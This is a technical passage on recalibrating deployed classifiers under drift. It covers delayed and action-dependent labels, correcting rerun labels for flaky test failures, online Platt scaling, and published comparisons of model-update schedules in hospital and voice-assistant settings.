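Late labels can also bias the estimate, because the two classes often become known at different times. One successful rerun proves a failure flaky, but with a budget of eight reruns, the team can call a failure persistent only after all eight have failed. If the team uses each label as soon as it arrives, the latest data will contain too many flaky failures. The same problem occurs when predicting death within 30 days, since a death may be known on day 3 but survival only on day 30. The team should group cases by decision date and leave out any group too recent to have all its labels.

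In the meantime, the operator can watch for missing and late inputs. Kopanitsa reports that these problems appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration. Only problems that appear first can give a warning, and series that drift in the same direction will often correlate even if they are unrelated. A rise in missing inputs is a good reason to request labels early, but the operator cannot work out from it how to change the probabilities.

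### Labels that depend on the action

Van Calster and colleagues point out that a successful model can invalidate its own predictions. Suppose 20 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 0.20 would have the outcome without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. Once doctors treat these patients, only 10 percent have the outcome. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these results, their predicted risk falls to 0.10, below a threshold of 0.128, and doctors stop giving a treatment that works. The hospital should record who received treatment and not take a lower event rate among treated patients as proof that the model overestimates risk.

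In other systems, the action determines whether a label exists, so the team must also rerun some failures it would otherwise escalate. If it reruns a random 5 percent of them, each one counts as 20 when the team combines them with the other reruns.

The excess-cost formula gives the expected loss from this audit. Rerunning a failure with a risk of 0.05 has an expected loss of 9 × (0.128 − 0.05) = 0.70, but for one with a risk of 0.11 the loss is only 0.16. It makes sense to sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where each label adds less loss and is more useful, and to weight each case by its own chance of selection.

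### Reruns that stop too early

Even a failure that the team reruns can get the wrong label, because a small number of reruns misses some flaky failures. A model trained on labels from three reruns estimates the chance of a pass within three reruns, while Zhu and colleagues' benchmark uses eight.

Their correction replaces the label with a probability. If any of the first three reruns passes, the training label is 1. If all three fail, the label is the probability that at least one of the next five would pass. To compute it, Zhu and colleagues assume that each failure has its own constant chance q of passing a rerun, and that q varies between failures according to a beta distribution. They estimate the distribution's parameters from the training data as α = 0.79 and β = 42.20. After three failed reruns, β increases by 3, and the new label is

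1 − (45.20/45.99) × (46.20/46.99) × (47.20/47.99) × (48.20/48.99) × (49.20/49.99) ≈ 0.08

With these parameters, a team would identify 5.3 percent of failures as flaky with three reruns and 12.8 percent with eight, so three reruns would miss more than half of the flaky failures that eight would find. If the team cut its reruns from eight to three, the calibration intercept would fall by about 0.97 even though the failures had not changed, and this could be mistaken for drift.

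Zhu and colleagues trained models on three-rerun labels from their simulator and tested them on eight-rerun labels, at a threshold of 0.128.

| Training method | ECE | Decision cost | Share of failures rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected labels | 0.320 | 757.4 | 99% |
| Corrected labels | 0.027 | 591.7 | 49% |
| Model of how many reruns pass | 0.028 | 525.5 | 38% |
| Same model, with reruns stopping at the first pass | 0.028 | 521.0 | 37% |
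| Model of each attempt's chance of passing | 0.039 | 551.5 | 44% |

Missing labels cannot be the main reason the ECE improved from 0.320 to 0.027. Training on labels that miss flaky failures should make a model's probabilities too low, but the uncorrected model's were far too high, since it reran 99 percent of failures. Its ECE is close to the 0.337 of the raw scores in the earlier temporal test, which suggests the same offset from training on balanced classes. A fairer comparison would first remove that offset from both the corrected and uncorrected models.

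The costs suggest that the test used the same 736 failures as before, for which escalating everything costs 648. If so, training on corrected labels lowers the cost by 9 percent compared with no model, and the two models of how many reruns pass lower it by 19 to 20 percent. Zhu and colleagues still prefer corrected labels as a default because many teams stop rerunning a failure once it passes and never record the full count. On these simulated data, though, stopping early did not harm the count model.

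On real TiDB failures, with three reruns for training and five for testing, the correction reduced the cost from 60.0 to 45.8. Modelling each attempt gave a lower ECE (0.106 compared with 0.157) but a higher cost (52.0). More than half of these failures were flaky, so rerunning everything would have cost less than 45.8 if the test set had fewer than about 79 failures. The test set would have had 68 if it was a fifth of the 341 labelled failures.

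### Choosing an update and a schedule

The operator can change the intercept, refit the calibrator or retrain the classifier, and has to decide how quickly old data should lose influence. The simplest approach is to refit on a rolling window. A smoother approach is to multiply the weight of old labels by a factor λ each period, which gives an effective memory of 1/(1 − λ) periods, or 20 periods when λ is 0.95 and 5 when λ is 0.80.

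Online Platt scaling updates the sigmoid's slope and intercept after every label. With the sigmoid on the log-odds, a case with log-odds z, calibrated probability p and outcome y (1 or 0) changes them by

intercept: + η × (y − p)  slope: + η × (y − p) × z

The step size η controls how fast the intercept adapts. At η = 0.05, a flaky failure with a probability of 0.128 raises the intercept by 0.044, and a persistent one lowers it by 0.006. If p(1 − p) averages 0.1, about 200 labels remove two thirds of an error in the intercept. But the intercept keeps fluctuating by about 0.16 even when nothing changes, which moves a probability of 0.128 by about 0.018. Halving η doubles the time needed and reduces the fluctuation by only 30 percent. The raw cut-off would therefore keep fluctuating for a team with few labels.

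Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, use a curve of this kind to monitor a model rather than correct each prediction. They trained three models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and followed them until 2023, with 1.74 million operations in all. ADWIN raised an alarm when the gap between the predictions and the curve grew, and returned a window of recent cases. They then used a statistical test on those cases to choose between keeping the model, changing the intercept, refitting the intercept and slope, and fitting a flexible curve, preferring the smaller change.

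In ten years, this led to two recalibrations of the model for deaths, four for pneumonia and six for readmissions. Two of the six readmission recalibrations came in 2014 and two in 2020, with none in most other years. An annual schedule would have been too slow in some years and unnecessary in others, which supports the 2017 kidney study's advice to update in response to drift instead of only on a fixed schedule.

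These updates were designed for the whole population and did not always help every group. When the performance gap between groups was already changing, an update closed it in some cases and widened it in others. Women had 7.6 percent of the operations in 2013 and 11.5 percent in 2023, so the results for men mostly determine any pooled correction. After an update, the operator should check the frequency near τ* in each large group as well as overall.

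Retraining is the only one of these updates that can restore a model's lost ability to rank cases. It also changes what every score means, so the new classifier needs its own calibrator and its own cut-off on the raw scores, but the probability threshold τ* stays the same. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that refitting a whole model on only a small set of new data risks overfitting.

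### A preregistered comparison of updates

Brom and Weigang compared updating methods on simulated streams of 9,000 voice-assistant requests, with a change partway through. In one stream, requests on new topics appeared. In another, two pairs of intents swapped their labels, which is a concept shift. In a third, the language changed from Portuguese to English, which hardly affected the model's accuracy. At least 95 percent of the answers the software accepted had to be right. People reviewed every rejected answer and audited a random 5 percent of accepted ones. A wrong accepted answer carried a penalty of 10, and each review or audit carried a penalty of 1.

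Brom and Weigang tested a Bayesian loop that retrained the model when the audits gave strong evidence that accuracy had fallen below the promised 95 percent. They had stated in advance that they would consider the loop useful if it beat the best competitor from the tuning runs in at least two of the three streams, without breaking the accuracy promise more often. That competitor retrained after every 3,000 requests. The table gives the average cost per request and the share of 500-request windows after the data changed that had accuracy below 95 percent.

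| Method | New topics: cost | New topics: windows below 95% | Swapped labels: cost | Swapped labels: windows below 95% | New language: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.920 | 94% | 0.883 | 96% | 0.427 |
| Bayesian loop | 0.764 | 86% | 0.825 | 93% | 0.402 |
| Retraining every 3,000 requests | 0.720 | 83% | 0.806 | 62% | 0.466 |
| Retraining after an ADWIN alarm | 0.795 | 88% | 0.883 | 96% | 0.427 |
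| Rolling recalibration | 0.742 | 57% | 0.781 | 38% | 0.406 |
| New threshold in every window | 0.668 | 37% | 0.773 | 21% | 0.413 |

The loop failed its test. It cost less than scheduled retraining only when the language changed, where it avoided retraining a model that still worked. When the change did harm the model, the loop reacted slowly. The median delay before the first retraining was 1,924 requests for new topics and 2,792 for swapped labels, or roughly 100 and 140 labels at about 25 audited answers per window. ADWIN almost never triggered retraining after the labels were swapped.

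Setting a new threshold in every window with Learn then Test met the promised 95 percent most often under both harmful changes. This comparison was exploratory, and the method had ranked last in the tuning runs. It also needed far more labels than the loop. For new topics, it used 302 labels per 1,000 requests, compared with 110 for the loop, and for swapped labels it used 572, compared with 133. The cost figures already include these reviews. Even so, more than a third of the windows after new topics appeared were below 95 percent, so Brom and Weigang conclude that a person should decide what to do with the model after a change this large.

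Rolling recalibration is closest to keeping one global threshold. It re-estimates the accuracy of each confidence range and accepts answers in every range where the estimate is at least 95 percent. With a λ of 0.90, it adapted too slowly. Lowering λ to 0.80, which shortens its memory, reduced the share of windows below 95 percent from 57 to 26 percent for new topics and from 38 to 22 percent for swapped labels. The costs fell to 0.728 for new topics and 0.762 for swapped labels, the latter lower than the cost of setting a new threshold in every window. On streams where the model still worked, the shorter memory added only 0.011 to 0.013 to the cost.

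None of these methods was designed to minimize cost, which would have required a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.95. The experiment therefore shows how to maintain a promised accuracy under drift, but not how well a cost-derived threshold works with an updated calibrator.

Brom and Weigang also tested a model that forecast whether the next value would rise in 1,428 monthly business and economic series. The target was 70 percent accuracy each month among the accepted forecasts. A threshold reset each month with Learn then Test, using the previous 12 months, missed the target in 42 percent of the 24 test months. Accepting only forecasts whose continually updated accuracy estimate was at least 70 percent never missed the target, but it accepted 382 of every 1,000 forecasts, while the reset threshold accepted 790. The fixed requirement was stricter because every range of confidence had to reach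 70 percent on its own, while the reset threshold required only that the accepted forecasts reach it on average.
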